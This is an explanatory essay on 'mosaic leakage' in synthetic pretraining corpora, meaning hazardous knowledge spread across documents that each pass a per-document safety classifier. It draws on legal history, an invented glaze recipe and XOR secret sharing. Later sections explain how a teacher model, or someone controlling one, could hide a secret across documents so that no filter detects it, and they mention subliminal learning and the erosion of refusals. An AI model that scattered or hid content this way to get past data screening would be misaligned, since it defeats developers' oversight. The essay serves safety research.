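# Mosaic leakage: when harmless synthetic documents together teach hazardous knowledge

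## What is mosaic leakage?

A large language model learns facts, skills and habits of speech by predicting trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). People once wrote nearly all of that text, but today another language model often writes a large part of it. The model that writes the text is called the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and the text the teacher writes is a synthetic corpus.

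Mosaic leakage is hazardous knowledge that a corpus teaches even though no single document in it is hazardous. The name comes from the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, the idea that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. Mosaic leakage matters for synthetic corpora because developers usually check training text for danger one document at a time. Such a check could be correct about every document and still miss a dangerous procedure spread across several of them. This definition leaves open whether mosaic leakage has ever occurred in a real student model.

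### Making the corpus

Some developers start with a list of topics. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Tencent and two universities built a pipeline to write textbooks for a student model. The team took 2,730 fields from China's national classification of disciplines, had a language model divide them into 12,657 narrower ones, and used both levels, for a total of 15,387 topics. Other developers start from existing text. The corpus in *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The textbooks in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) started from keywords from a random sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

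Next, the developers turn topics into prompts. For each topic, Tao and colleagues had a model write 10 to 15 short statements. They used each statement to fetch the 100 best-matching passages from an existing training corpus, then grouped the passages by subtopic. A model then wrote tables of contents for sixteen versions of a book on the topic, one for each combination of four audiences and four styles.

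The teacher then writes the text, with or without source passages. In the Tencent pipeline, an open model from the Qwen family wrote each section from ten chunks of source text, producing 686,000 books totaling 32 billion tokens. The teacher in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* wrote each new chapter from a keyword and instructions. This difference matters for leakage because most facts in a source-grounded book come from passages that somebody could inspect beforehand, whereas a teacher writing without source text can include anything it learned in training.

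Cleaning comes next. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a filter that searches a whole corpus for shared runs of five tokens and drops texts that nearly copy others or repeat themselves. The filter compares documents only by their wording, so two documents that give the same fact in different words both survive. Tao and colleagues also had a model reject badly planned tables of contents (91.8% passed), and they removed books that overlapped with the benchmark tests they planned to use. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists format checks, removal of duplicates and task-specific filters for its synthetic questions and answers. All of these steps check quality. Checking for danger is a further step, normally done with a per-document classifier, a program that scores each document for hazard independently of the others. The documents that pass are used to train the student.

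Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for their family of open models. About 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web pages, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens, but the report does not give the synthetic share. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA had a teacher model rewrite mid-to-high-quality web text from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nobody reads a corpus of that size, so programs do whatever screening takes place.

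Developers publish much less about the hazard check than about the rest. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model whose 20.7 trillion training tokens include large-scale synthetic data, mentions a model that detects "policy-prohibited data" as part of the pipeline for web text. According to the *gpt oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight models for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The *gpt 5* system card also mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful material out. Both OpenAI documents discuss training data in general and do not single out synthetic text.

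### Why developers filter, and how a classifier decides

Some knowledge could help a person do great damage, and developers no longer assume that their models lack it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects several developers' admissions of this from 2025. For example, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

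The usual remedy is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also monitor inputs and outputs. These measures offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and alter it. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid existing protections. Filtering is meant to keep the student from learning the dangerous material at all. The researchers reasoned that this would make the knowledge much harder for an attacker to extract, and their experiments with biology text gave this considerable support.

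A classifier gives each document a harm score, and the developer removes documents that score at or above a chosen threshold. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and counted documents scoring 3 or higher as harmful. These documents contained 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the 500-billion-token sample. A threshold of 2 would have classed at least as much text as harmful.

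Any threshold produces false alarms, which are harmless documents that the classifier flags, and misses, which are hazardous documents that it passes. For a given classifier, a stricter threshold lets fewer hazardous documents through but also throws away more harmless ones, so the student learns less ordinary biology or chemistry.

O'Brien and colleagues show how much acceptable text a filter can remove along with the hazardous text. They began with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, over 90% of the total, without further review. Their strict version removed all the others, which made up 9.36% of the documents in a late stage of training that used more specialised text. A milder version passed the flagged documents from that stage to a classifier trained on examples labelled by experts, and removed only those the classifier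 also rejected, or 4.96% of the stage's documents. The classifier therefore judged nearly half of the flagged documents acceptable. The researchers still chose to over-filter, because they worried more about missing hazardous documents than about removing harmless ones.

All of these decisions concern one document at a time, and so do some figures that seem to describe a whole corpus. The PleIAs team had an outside program annotate its synthetic corpus for quality and safety, and the corpus tied with a cleaned copy of Wikipedia at the top of the safety scale. That is reassuring, but the program annotates each document separately. A corpus-wide score like this combines those separate ratings and doesn't measure what the documents teach together.

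### The definition, and what falls outside it

A classifier gives each document *d* a score *s(d)*, and *d* stays in the corpus when *s(d)* is below a threshold *t*. Let *h(d)* = 1 if *d* is hazardous by itself and *h(d)* = 0 if it is not. A false alarm is a document with *h(d)* = 0 and *s(d)* ≥ *t*, and a miss is one with *h(d)* = 1 and *s(d)* < *t*. Mosaic leakage occurs when *h(d)* = 0 for every document in the corpus, but a student that trains on the corpus gains knowledge that would give *h(d\*)* = 1 if someone wrote it out as a single document *d\**. The documents that supply the pieces of this knowledge are called fragments. For example, eight fragments might each mention one setting of an imaginary machine with eight dials. Mosaic leakage can occur even if no one scattered the pieces on purpose.

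Whether a case counts as mosaic leakage depends on what counts as a document, which developers can partly choose. Tao and colleagues trained one student model on whole books, with a median length of 44,200 tokens, and another on the same text with each section as a separate document. Suppose a dangerous procedure were scattered across the sections of one such book. A classifier that checked the whole book and passed it would have made an ordinary error, but one that checked the sections separately could have been right to pass them all, which would make this a case of mosaic leakage.

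Mosaic leakage is most easily confused with a classifier missing a hazardous document, because the student may end up with the same hazardous knowledge either way. An expert would have rejected the missed document, and a better classifier would have caught it. In mosaic leakage, an expert who reads the documents one at a time agrees with the classifier that each is harmless.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is stranger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the set-up. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then has it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences contain no reference to cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes comes to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one Qwen model, and another group found it in one of Google's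 Gemma models.

Here too every document looks innocent, but what the student learns is unrelated to what the text means. An expert with the whole corpus and unlimited time could in principle write out the dangerous procedure from a mosaic, because the pieces are there in plain language, but would learn nothing about cats from the number sequences. A search for pieces of meaning that fit together could therefore catch a mosaic but not a subliminal signal. Researchers dispute how general the subliminal effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it, in its title, to LoRA, a method of further training that uses little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

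A corpus can also make a model more dangerous without teaching it anything. O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and others (2023), who concluded that further training rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them. Refusals may be such a wrapper. Minder and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which later training eroded the good behaviour that developers had instilled. A student trained on harmless text could therefore lose some of its reluctance and start to answer dangerous questions that it used to decline. If it already knew the answers, nothing leaked from the corpus. To demonstrate mosaic leakage, an experimenter has to rule out this explanation, which requires knowing what the student could do before the training with its refusals removed.

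### Three conditions for a leak

Mosaic leakage occurs only if the corpus contains the fragments, the student learns them, and the student or its user can combine them.

The fragments must be present, and whether they are depends on what counts as part of the corpus. The PleIAs team tested its largest student model, trained only on the synthetic corpus, with questions about various subjects. The model declined to answer for 20% of the subjects that the source articles covered and 67% of those they did not. A comparable model trained on web text declined for only 7% of the subjects missing from the articles, since the web covered many of them. Most student models train on synthetic and web text together. If the synthetic corpus held six of eight fragments and the web pages held the other two, even a perfect inspection of the synthetic text would not find the whole set.

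A model may see a fact once among trillions of tokens and retain nothing usable. It is more likely to learn a fact from a synthetic corpus than the corpus's size suggests, because the makers of these corpora deliberately restate things. The PleIAs team built a hundred training examples from every segment of its source articles, and the Tencent pipeline generated up to 48 books on a single topic. This repetition is meant to help models retain useful facts, and there is no obvious reason why it should work less well for a fragment of hazardous knowledge.

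Either the student or the user can join the pieces. The student might do it alone, by drawing a conclusion from facts that were in its training data but not in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Or the user might ask for the pieces separately, then assemble them on paper or paste them into one prompt. Pasting can work, since O'Brien and colleagues found that models with filtered training data could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. But the user has to know which questions to ask, and someone who already knows all of them may have most of the answer, in which case the student adds little to the danger. How much of the hazard lies in the pieces and how much in the plan for combining them varies by procedure.

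A per-document classifier can't detect mosaic leakage, because it excludes only documents that are hazardous by themselves, and fragments by definition are not. Detecting it requires corpus-level screening, which means any check that judges documents together, by what they teach or reveal in combination. The question is whether a developer can use such a check to find out, even when every document has rightly passed on its own, that the corpus contains the pieces of something dangerous, that a student trained on it will learn them, and that somebody could put them together. The developer needs to know this before releasing the student.

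## Where does the idea come from, and how has it fared?

The mosaic effect entered American law through disputes over government secrets. Officials justified withholding harmless-looking information by arguing that an adversary could combine it with other information. Judges have usually accepted this argument. Critics agree that harmless pieces of information can together reveal a secret, but they object that officials can use the argument to withhold almost anything. Proposals to remove harmless documents from a corpus because of what they might teach together face the same objection.

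### In the courts

Victor Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. He resigned in 1969, and in 1972 he offered several magazines an article about his experiences as an agent. The government sued. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit appeals court ruled that he had to show the CIA his writing about intelligence before he published it, and that the agency could block classified information that was not already public. The judges declined to check whether the agency had been right to classify an item. They reasoned that the importance of one item may depend on knowing many others, so "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" can matter a great deal to somebody with a broad view, and that judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to have that view.

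One of the three judges, Craven, agreed with the result but would not accept that courts may never review a classification. The government's handling of Marchetti's later book gives Craven's position some support. It first ordered 339 deletions, then cut its request to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Some of these deletions may not have rested on a mosaic argument.

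The image of the mosaic comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a surveillance case in the D.C. Circuit. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for collecting their international messages without a warrant. They needed the agency to say whether it had acquired their messages, but the government refused to confirm or deny it. The judges upheld the refusal and rejected as naive the plaintiffs' view that a simple yes or no could not expose how the agency worked. They reasoned that a foreign government that had communicated with several of the plaintiffs could compare those whose messages the NSA had acquired with those whose messages it had not, and so work out which communication circuits the agency monitored. They likened intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands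 of innocuous pieces.

Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, read the same secret affidavits as his colleagues and came to the opposite conclusion. Congressional hearings had already revealed much about one of the two surveillance programmes, and he did not believe that a few more admissions would endanger anyone. He also pointed out that if the answers stayed secret, no court could examine whether the surveillance was lawful.

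The Supreme Court took up the argument in a case about MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation that ran from 1953 to 1966. In 1977 a lawyer and a doctor requested its records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The CIA released the grant proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named. It withheld the names of 21 other institutions and all 185 researchers.

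In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources" protected by law. It also let the CIA withhold the names of their institutions, because it accepted that somebody who knew the project well could often deduce the researcher from the institution. The justices deferred to the agency's director because he was familiar with "the whole picture" and judges were not. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, thought the Court had defined "intelligence source" far too broadly. But his narrower definition would also have protected material that leads to a confidential source, so he did not dispute the mosaic reasoning itself.

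### After 2001

While investigating the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained 762 people and later deported most of them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). Advocacy groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and for the dates and places of arrest and detention. Justice Department lawyers argued in *DOJ Reply in Support of Summary Judgment* (2002) that "seemingly innocuous fragments" could show a trained eye the full mosaic of the investigation.

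The trial court accepted only part of this. It ordered the government to release the names, partly because terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody, and partly because the government had itself named several detainees. It also held that the exemption for law-enforcement records required an individual assessment, and that a general appeal to the mosaic was not a substitute. But it let the government withhold the dates and places, since these would help anyone looking for patterns in the investigation. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold everything in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004).

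The government had also closed the deportation hearings of "special interest" detainees to the public, and the appeals courts disagreed about whether this was constitutional. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit held that a blanket closure violated the First Amendment. Comstock (2002), a Justice Department spokeswoman, replied in *Statement of Barbara Comstock, Director of Public Affairs* that the court had recognised a compelling interest in closing hearings that could help terrorists evade detection. The court had objected to the breadth of the rule.

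Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the closures. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes its reasoning that evidence presented at a hearing could help terrorists change their habits, while the absence of other evidence could reveal what the investigation had yet to discover. By that reasoning, no hearing is safe to open, whatever evidence officials present. Even the court's chief judge, Edward Becker, called the rationale "speculative", according to The Nation's *Letter From Newark*.

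Private citizens have since used the argument against the government. Police tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month, and the D.C. Circuit found that a month of trips revealed a full picture of his life that a single trip would not. Just Security argues that if the risk of combining facts can justify government secrecy, it should also protect personal privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has asked how a court can tell when the pieces have become a mosaic, and courts have not given a general answer in either the secrecy or the privacy cases.

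### The compilation rule

Officials who classify documents work under a tighter version of the idea. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set out in section 1.7(e) when they may classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. The items must together reveal "an additional association or relationship", and that association must satisfy two conditions:

- it meets the order's standards for classification in its own right;
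- the individual items do not already reveal it.

To be classified, information must belong to the government or be under its control, and it must concern one of eight listed subjects, such as intelligence methods or weapons of mass destruction. An authorised official must determine that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, officials must leave it unclassified.

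Suppose the government owns the imaginary machine with eight dials, and a rival could do real harm by starting it. Eight memos each give one setting, which means little on its own. Together they reveal how to start the machine, so an official may classify the set. If one memo listed all eight settings, the official would simply classify that memo. If the memos described only the machine's paint, they would stay unclassified no matter how many more were added, because quantity alone does not create a new association.

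This rule is close to the definition of mosaic leakage. The association corresponds to *d\**, the hazardous whole, and the second condition excludes missed documents. The rule also holds officials to a higher standard than some courts have, because an official who classifies a compilation must know what it reveals and what harm would follow. In the detainee case, the government persuaded the appeals court with a much vaguer claim about the course and direction of an investigation.

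Most people who mark documents follow classification guides instead of making such judgments themselves. Agencies write these guides to tell staff how to mark each kind of information, and a senior official responsible for the programme must approve each one personally and in writing. Under the order, agencies must promptly add new classification decisions to their guides, so a decision to classify a compilation should end up in one too. In the machine's guide, one line might list any single setting as unclassified, and the next might list all eight settings together as secret. A clerk who knows nothing about the machine can then apply the decision, and two clerks in different offices should reach the same result. A later section discusses using such written lists to screen a corpus.

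A guide covers only the combinations somebody has thought of. The order partly addresses this by requiring agencies to review their guidance periodically with the help of subject experts. Publishing a guide can also be dangerous, because readers can learn from an entry that names a combination which pieces to look for.

### Three attempts to join the pieces

Court cases seldom show whether anyone could have assembled the secret from fragments. Episodes in which someone did combine fragments are better evidence, although the fragments and the person combining them contributed in very different proportions.

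The Nth Country Experiment is the best-known example. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country with no access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. It gave the task to physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work, and allowed them only unclassified literature. Two began the work, and a third later replaced one of them. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts apparently considered credible.

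The public literature clearly held a great deal, but the physicists contributed at least as much. They knew which questions to ask, could judge which papers to trust, and could calculate what the papers left out. Unlike a reader in a library, they could also describe an experiment and have the laboratory's specialists estimate its outcome. Nobody built the weapon. The experiment therefore shows that trained people could make a lot of progress from open sources, which is a weaker claim than that the open sources contained the design.

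In the *Progressive* case of 1979, the person who pieced the information together had much less training. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, set out to explain the principle of the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a political magazine. He said he had worked only from public sources, tours of weapons plants and interviews. The government sued to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when a private person produces it. It argued that it could censor information from public sources if someone combined it into something that would cause immediate and irreparable harm.

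Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought that it might help a medium-sized country to build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also found that some of the article's central concepts were not public. If he was right, the article was only partly a mosaic, and some of the danger came from a few pieces that were sensitive by themselves. Morland's own contribution was to keep forming guesses, putting them to people who knew more, and revising them. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress a private person's synthesis of public facts.

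The fragments contributed most in a case that involved no secret. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* in 1986. Raynaud's disease makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten painfully in the cold. Some medical papers reported that patients tended to have thicker blood and platelets that clumped more readily. Others reported that fish oil thinned blood and made platelets less prone to clump. The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

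A student could easily draw the conclusion once the two findings were side by side. Swanson's contribution was to pair them, out of all the topics in medicine he might have compared. His conclusion was only a hypothesis. In a small controlled trial published in 1989, fish oil improved tolerance of cold in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness. This example is more worrying for mosaic leakage than the weapons designers. When the final inference is easy and the hard part is bringing the right documents together, a corpus that happens to contain both removes much of the difficulty.

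### What the critics object to

Jameel Jaffer, a lawyer who writes on national security, separates two uses of the theory. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) writes that it is uncontroversial as a description of the world, since insignificant information may become significant in combination. It becomes controversial when officials use it to argue for withholding a document or silencing a speaker. Swanson's inference is good evidence for the theory as a description, but it doesn't help settle whether the government should have released the detainees' names.

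The legal scholar David Pozen made the fullest criticism of the mosaic theory in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. According to the abstract posted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, he regards the theory as "essentially valid" but finds that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and prone to overbreadth and abuse. He therefore wants judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

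An official who wants to withhold an item claims that it would reveal a secret when combined with everything an adversary already knows. If the official never has to specify what the adversary knows, the claim is unfalsifiable, because for nearly any item one can imagine an adversary who holds every other piece of some secret. The claim is also overbroad, since the same reasoning applies equally well to nearly any other item.

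The government replies that a judge cannot see *K*, because only the intelligence agencies have some idea of what an adversary has collected. A judge who finds an item trivial may be the uninformed reader whom the Marchetti judges described. A public explanation could also do damage. The Supreme Court conceded in the MKULTRA case that explaining why an agency must withhold something can convey valuable information.

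This argument has some merit, but it supports less secrecy than the government has used it to justify. The agencies cannot see *K* either, so they estimate it, and a judge can ask what the estimate is based on. The explanation need not be public. In the NSA case, the judges read secret affidavits and heard testimony in private, so the agency could have told them exactly which inference it feared. In the more convincing decisions in this history, somebody did name the inference: an observer who learns the institution can deduce the researcher, or a government that knows whose messages the NSA acquired can work out which circuits the agency monitored. Readers can dispute these claims by asking how likely the deduction is or whether the adversary could already make it. The Third Circuit's reasoning about closed hearings contains no comparable claim to check.

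A developer who screens a corpus should likewise name the combination they fear. Suppose a reviewer wants to remove a memo that gives the setting of dial six. The objection that someone might know the other settings would justify removing every memo that mentions the machine, and eventually most engineering documents. To make a useful objection, the reviewer would have to say that the memo completes a set of eight, where the other seven settings are, and what a person could do with all of them. Other people can test that claim by looking for the seven settings in the corpus and in the student's other training data, and by asking whether the user would still need expertise that neither supplies. If two of the settings are missing everywhere, the memo can stay.

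Developers have an advantage over judges because they hold the corpus and can search it. But they are worse placed to name the combinations to look for, because someone has to think of each one first, and a teacher model that writes billions of tokens may scatter the pieces of a procedure that nobody has listed.

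## Why can every document pass while the corpus fails?

Even when a developer knows exactly which dangerous procedure to look for, checking documents one at a time can miss it, because a reader's chance of completing the procedure may stay close to zero until the reader has the last few pieces.

Showing how this happens takes a measure of hazard that comes in degrees, where the definition of mosaic leakage needed only a yes or no. Let *p₀* be a reader's chance of completing the procedure before reading anything, *p(d)* the chance after reading document *d* alone, and *p(D)* the chance after reading the whole corpus *D*. The hazard of a document and the hazard of the corpus are then:

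*h(d)* = *p(d)* − *p₀*

*H(D)* = *p(D)* − *p₀*

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, similarly value information by how well a decision-maker can expect to do after learning it. They prove that more information never makes the expected result worse for an ideal decision-maker. *H(D)* describes a careful reader who remembers the whole corpus. Real readers overlook and forget things, and *H(D)* does not measure how much a student model would retain.

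### A glaze with eight settings

Imagine a pottery glaze, Corran blue, whose recipe a developer wants to keep out of a student model. The glaze is invented, and so are all the figures about it. A potter must get eight settings right, each setting has ten plausible values, and one wrong value spoils the firing. Somebody who guesses all eight has one chance in a hundred million. A document that gives one setting leaves seven to guess, which raises the chance to one in ten million. For each of the eight documents, therefore:

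*h(d)* = 0.0000001 − 0.00000001 = 0.00000009

Someone who reads all eight documents knows the recipe, so *H(D)* is almost exactly 1. The hazards of the individual documents add up to 0.00000072, less than a millionth of the corpus's hazard.

The first seven documents raise the chance to 0.1, and the eighth raises it to 1. The eighth appears to cause most of the rise only because it comes last. If the reader took the documents in reverse order, a different one would appear to cause it.

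A patient potter can also test guesses. A potter with a thousand test tiles needs only five documents, because the three settings still unknown have only a thousand possible combinations. One document alone still raises this potter's chance of success by only 0.00009.

Some invasions of privacy have the same structure. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a person who confides in a friend. The friend mentions the secret at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. The paper defines a compositional harm as one in which every step is lawful by itself, but removing or changing any step would have prevented the harm. A reviewer who examined only one step would rightly find nothing wrong with it.

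### Scores and thresholds

The table shows scores a classifier might give some documents about pottery and the eight fragments, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hazardous).

| Document | What it gives of the recipe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The complete recipe on one page (for comparison, not in the corpus) | All eight settings | 0.94 |
| Safety sheet on metals in coloured glazes | Nothing | 0.41 |
| Beginner's guide to firing a kiln | Nothing | 0.34 |
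| Museum essay on ash glazes | Nothing | 0.26 |
| Answers to potters' questions about pinholes | Time at top temperature: 50 minutes | 0.17 |
| History of a village kiln | Top temperature: 1,265 °C | 0.14 |
| Profile of a retired potter | Length of dip: 7 seconds | 0.11 |
| Article on why bricks crack | Cooling: 65 degrees an hour | 0.08 |
| Catalogue of sieves | Mesh: 120 | 0.06 |
| Advice on damp storerooms | Drying: 31 hours | 0.05 |
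| Gardening column on wood ash | Ash in the dry mix: 37% | 0.04 |
| School exercise on ratios | Water: 840 ml per kilogram | 0.03 |

The classifier gives high scores to text that resembles the recipe. A kiln guide resembles it more than a gardening column does, although the guide contains none of the settings.

At a threshold of 0.5, every document in the corpus passes, and an expert would agree. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 removes the safety sheet and the kiln guide, and lowering it to 0.2 also removes the museum essay, but all eight settings remain. The filter removes the first fragment only at 0.17. Even then, a reader who lacks one setting has a one in ten chance of guessing it, and another document may supply it. To reduce the chance to one in a thousand, the developer must remove three fragments, which takes a threshold of 0.11. That threshold probably also removes most ordinary writing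 about pottery.

A better classifier might not help. Suppose it could measure *h(d)* perfectly, and the reader is a novice who would spoil 99 firings in 100 even with the full recipe. The kiln guide raises the novice's chance of success from 1% to 50%, while any single setting raises it to 10%. The guide's *h(d)* is therefore more than five times that of a fragment. A perfect ranking would still put the guide above the fragments, so the developer would have to discard it first. A developer who knows the recipe could search for the settings directly, but that is a different kind of check.

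The developer also cannot repair the check by combining the scores afterwards. For example, each document in one set of eight might give a different setting of the glaze, while all eight documents in a second set give the same setting, the length of the dip. Every document in both sets has the same *h(d)*, so a formula that takes only those eight scores must return the same result for both sets, even though only the first set teaches the whole recipe.

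Forecasters face the same obstacle when they merge several experts' estimates. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, note that no merging rule can guarantee a useful result unless the experts' information fits together in a favourable way. Their own guarantees apply when the pieces of information are substitutes, which means roughly that each piece is worth less to somebody who already has the others. Eight documents that repeat the length of the dip are substitutes, while eight different settings are complements, because each is worth more to a reader who has the rest. Temperature and dew point are complements in an example from Chen and Waggoner, since neither alone helps much in predicting rain, but rain is much more likely when the two are close.

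### Two strings that reveal nothing apart

In the glaze example, *h(d)* is tiny but above zero, so a sensitive enough classifier might detect it. Secret sharing, a cryptographic method, makes *h(d)* exactly zero.

The method uses XOR, an operation that returns 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) explains it with two coins and a target that equals 0 if both coins land the same way up, and 1 otherwise. Somebody who sees only one coin still has even odds of guessing the target, and needs to see both to know it. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls XOR the canonical example of information that only the whole provides. The two inputs together carry one bit about the result, but neither carries any alone.

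A longer secret, written as a string *s* of *n* bits, can be shared across two documents. One document contains a random string *r*, generated by *n* fair coin tosses, and the other contains *t* = *r* XOR *s*, computed bit by bit.

- The string *r* alone reveals nothing about *s*, because the coin tosses had nothing to do with *s*.
- The string *t* alone reveals nothing either. For any candidate secret *s*, exactly one random string would have produced the observed *t*, namely *t* XOR *s*, and the coin had a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing it. That chance is the same for every candidate. By Bayes' rule, somebody who sees *t* must therefore give each candidate the same probability as before.
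- Together the strings give the secret exactly, because *r* XOR *t* = *r* XOR *r* XOR *s* = *s*. Any string XORed with itself is all zeros.

So *h* is 0 for both documents, while *H* is 1 − *p₀*. If all secrets are equally likely at the start, *p₀* is 1 in 2ⁿ. Claude Shannon used the term perfect secrecy for a message that leaves every probability unchanged. *Sharing Graphs* (2010) applies his definition to a single share of a secret.

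The dip for Corran blue lasts 7 seconds, or 0111 in binary. Suppose the coin flips give 1010, which is 10. Then *t* is 1101, which is 13. One document might mention ten bowls on a shelf, and the other might mention thirteen steps to a cellar. A reader who finds only the thirteen steps cannot rule out any dip from 0 to 15 seconds, because each length fits exactly one number of bowls.

The method extends to any number of parts, as *Oblivis* (2026) explains. To split a secret into eight parts, the writer picks seven random strings and XORs them all with the secret to make the eighth. An inspector who read any seven of the eight documents together would learn nothing about the secret, even with unlimited skill and time.

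No check that examines documents one at a time can be reliable against every possible corpus, because in this case no single document contains the evidence it would need. Training the classifier on better data would not change that.

### Why ordinary prose is milder

A teacher model that writes textbooks produces sentences about glazes, not random strings that happen to cancel out. A sentence about a glaze usually has a subject, a number and a unit. "Corran blue cools at 65 degrees an hour" reveals one setting completely and shows what the number is for. Anyone who collects every sentence that mentions Corran blue will find this one.

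The secret-sharing documents have no such label. A reader would have to know that the bowls belong with the steps, and to combine the two numbers with XOR. The corpus does not contain that knowledge, and without it the numbers are useless. The features that make a prose fragment usable also make it easier to find.

Some fragments fall in between. The school exercise on ratios might have a potter add 840 ml of water to each kilogram of powder without naming Corran blue. A search for the name would miss it, but a reader would also have trouble recognising the number as part of the recipe unless another document connects the exercise to the glaze, perhaps by naming the same potter. The calculation above holds only if the reader recognises all eight settings, so it overstates *H(D)* for a corpus whose fragments lack such links.

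The proof therefore shows a limit on what single-document checks can guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary text comes near that limit. It would apply more directly if a teacher, or a person controlling one, deliberately hid a secret in the corpus. Even then, the student or its user would need the key to recover it.

### Could each document have a small allowance?

A developer might accept that no document is perfectly harmless and let each one leak a small amount, set so that the total for the corpus stays safe. This idea has a long history in privacy research, and whether it works depends on how the leaks combine.

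The allowance needs a unit. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) divide the chance of guessing a secret after an observation by the chance before it, and take the logarithm. They use the largest such ratio over anything the observer might want to guess. They argue that a ratio suits passwords and similar secrets better than a difference such as *h(d)*, because these secrets are hard to guess to begin with. Revealing one setting of the glaze multiplies the reader's chance of guessing correctly by ten, a leak of about 3.3 bits. Revealing all eight settings leaks about 26.6 bits, eight times as much.

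These leaks simply add up because the recipe fixes every setting. Issa and colleagues prove that two observations together leak at most the sum of their separate leaks if they are independent once the secret is known. The strings *r* and *t* violate this condition because anyone who knows the secret and sees *r* can compute *t*. Together they leak *n* bits, although each string alone leaks none.

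Researchers have studied the same problem in the answers a language model gives to a user. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "mosaic" for permissible outputs that a user can combine into something impermissible. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure and limit what such a user learns.

In their model, a filter stands between the user and the language model and may replace a reply. The user wants the answer to a malicious question. Let *A* be the set of answers that count as forbidden knowledge, *p(a)* the user's belief in answer *a* at the start, and *p(a|c)* the belief after a record *c* of questions and replies. For one record, the leakage is:

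Σ *p(a|c)* log [ *p(a|c)* / *p(a)* ], summed over the answers *a* in *A*

The expected impermissible information leakage, *I*, is the average of this sum over the records the filtered model could produce. It counts only forbidden answers, so a reply that makes the user certain of a permitted answer is not a failure.

A filter satisfies the (*k*, *ε*) bound for a malicious question if *I* is at most *ε* for every starting belief *p* in a chosen collection Φ and every set of *k* questions the user could ask. Checking all those sets quickly becomes impractical. For comparison, a corpus of a million documents contains about 2.5 × 10⁴³ sets of eight.

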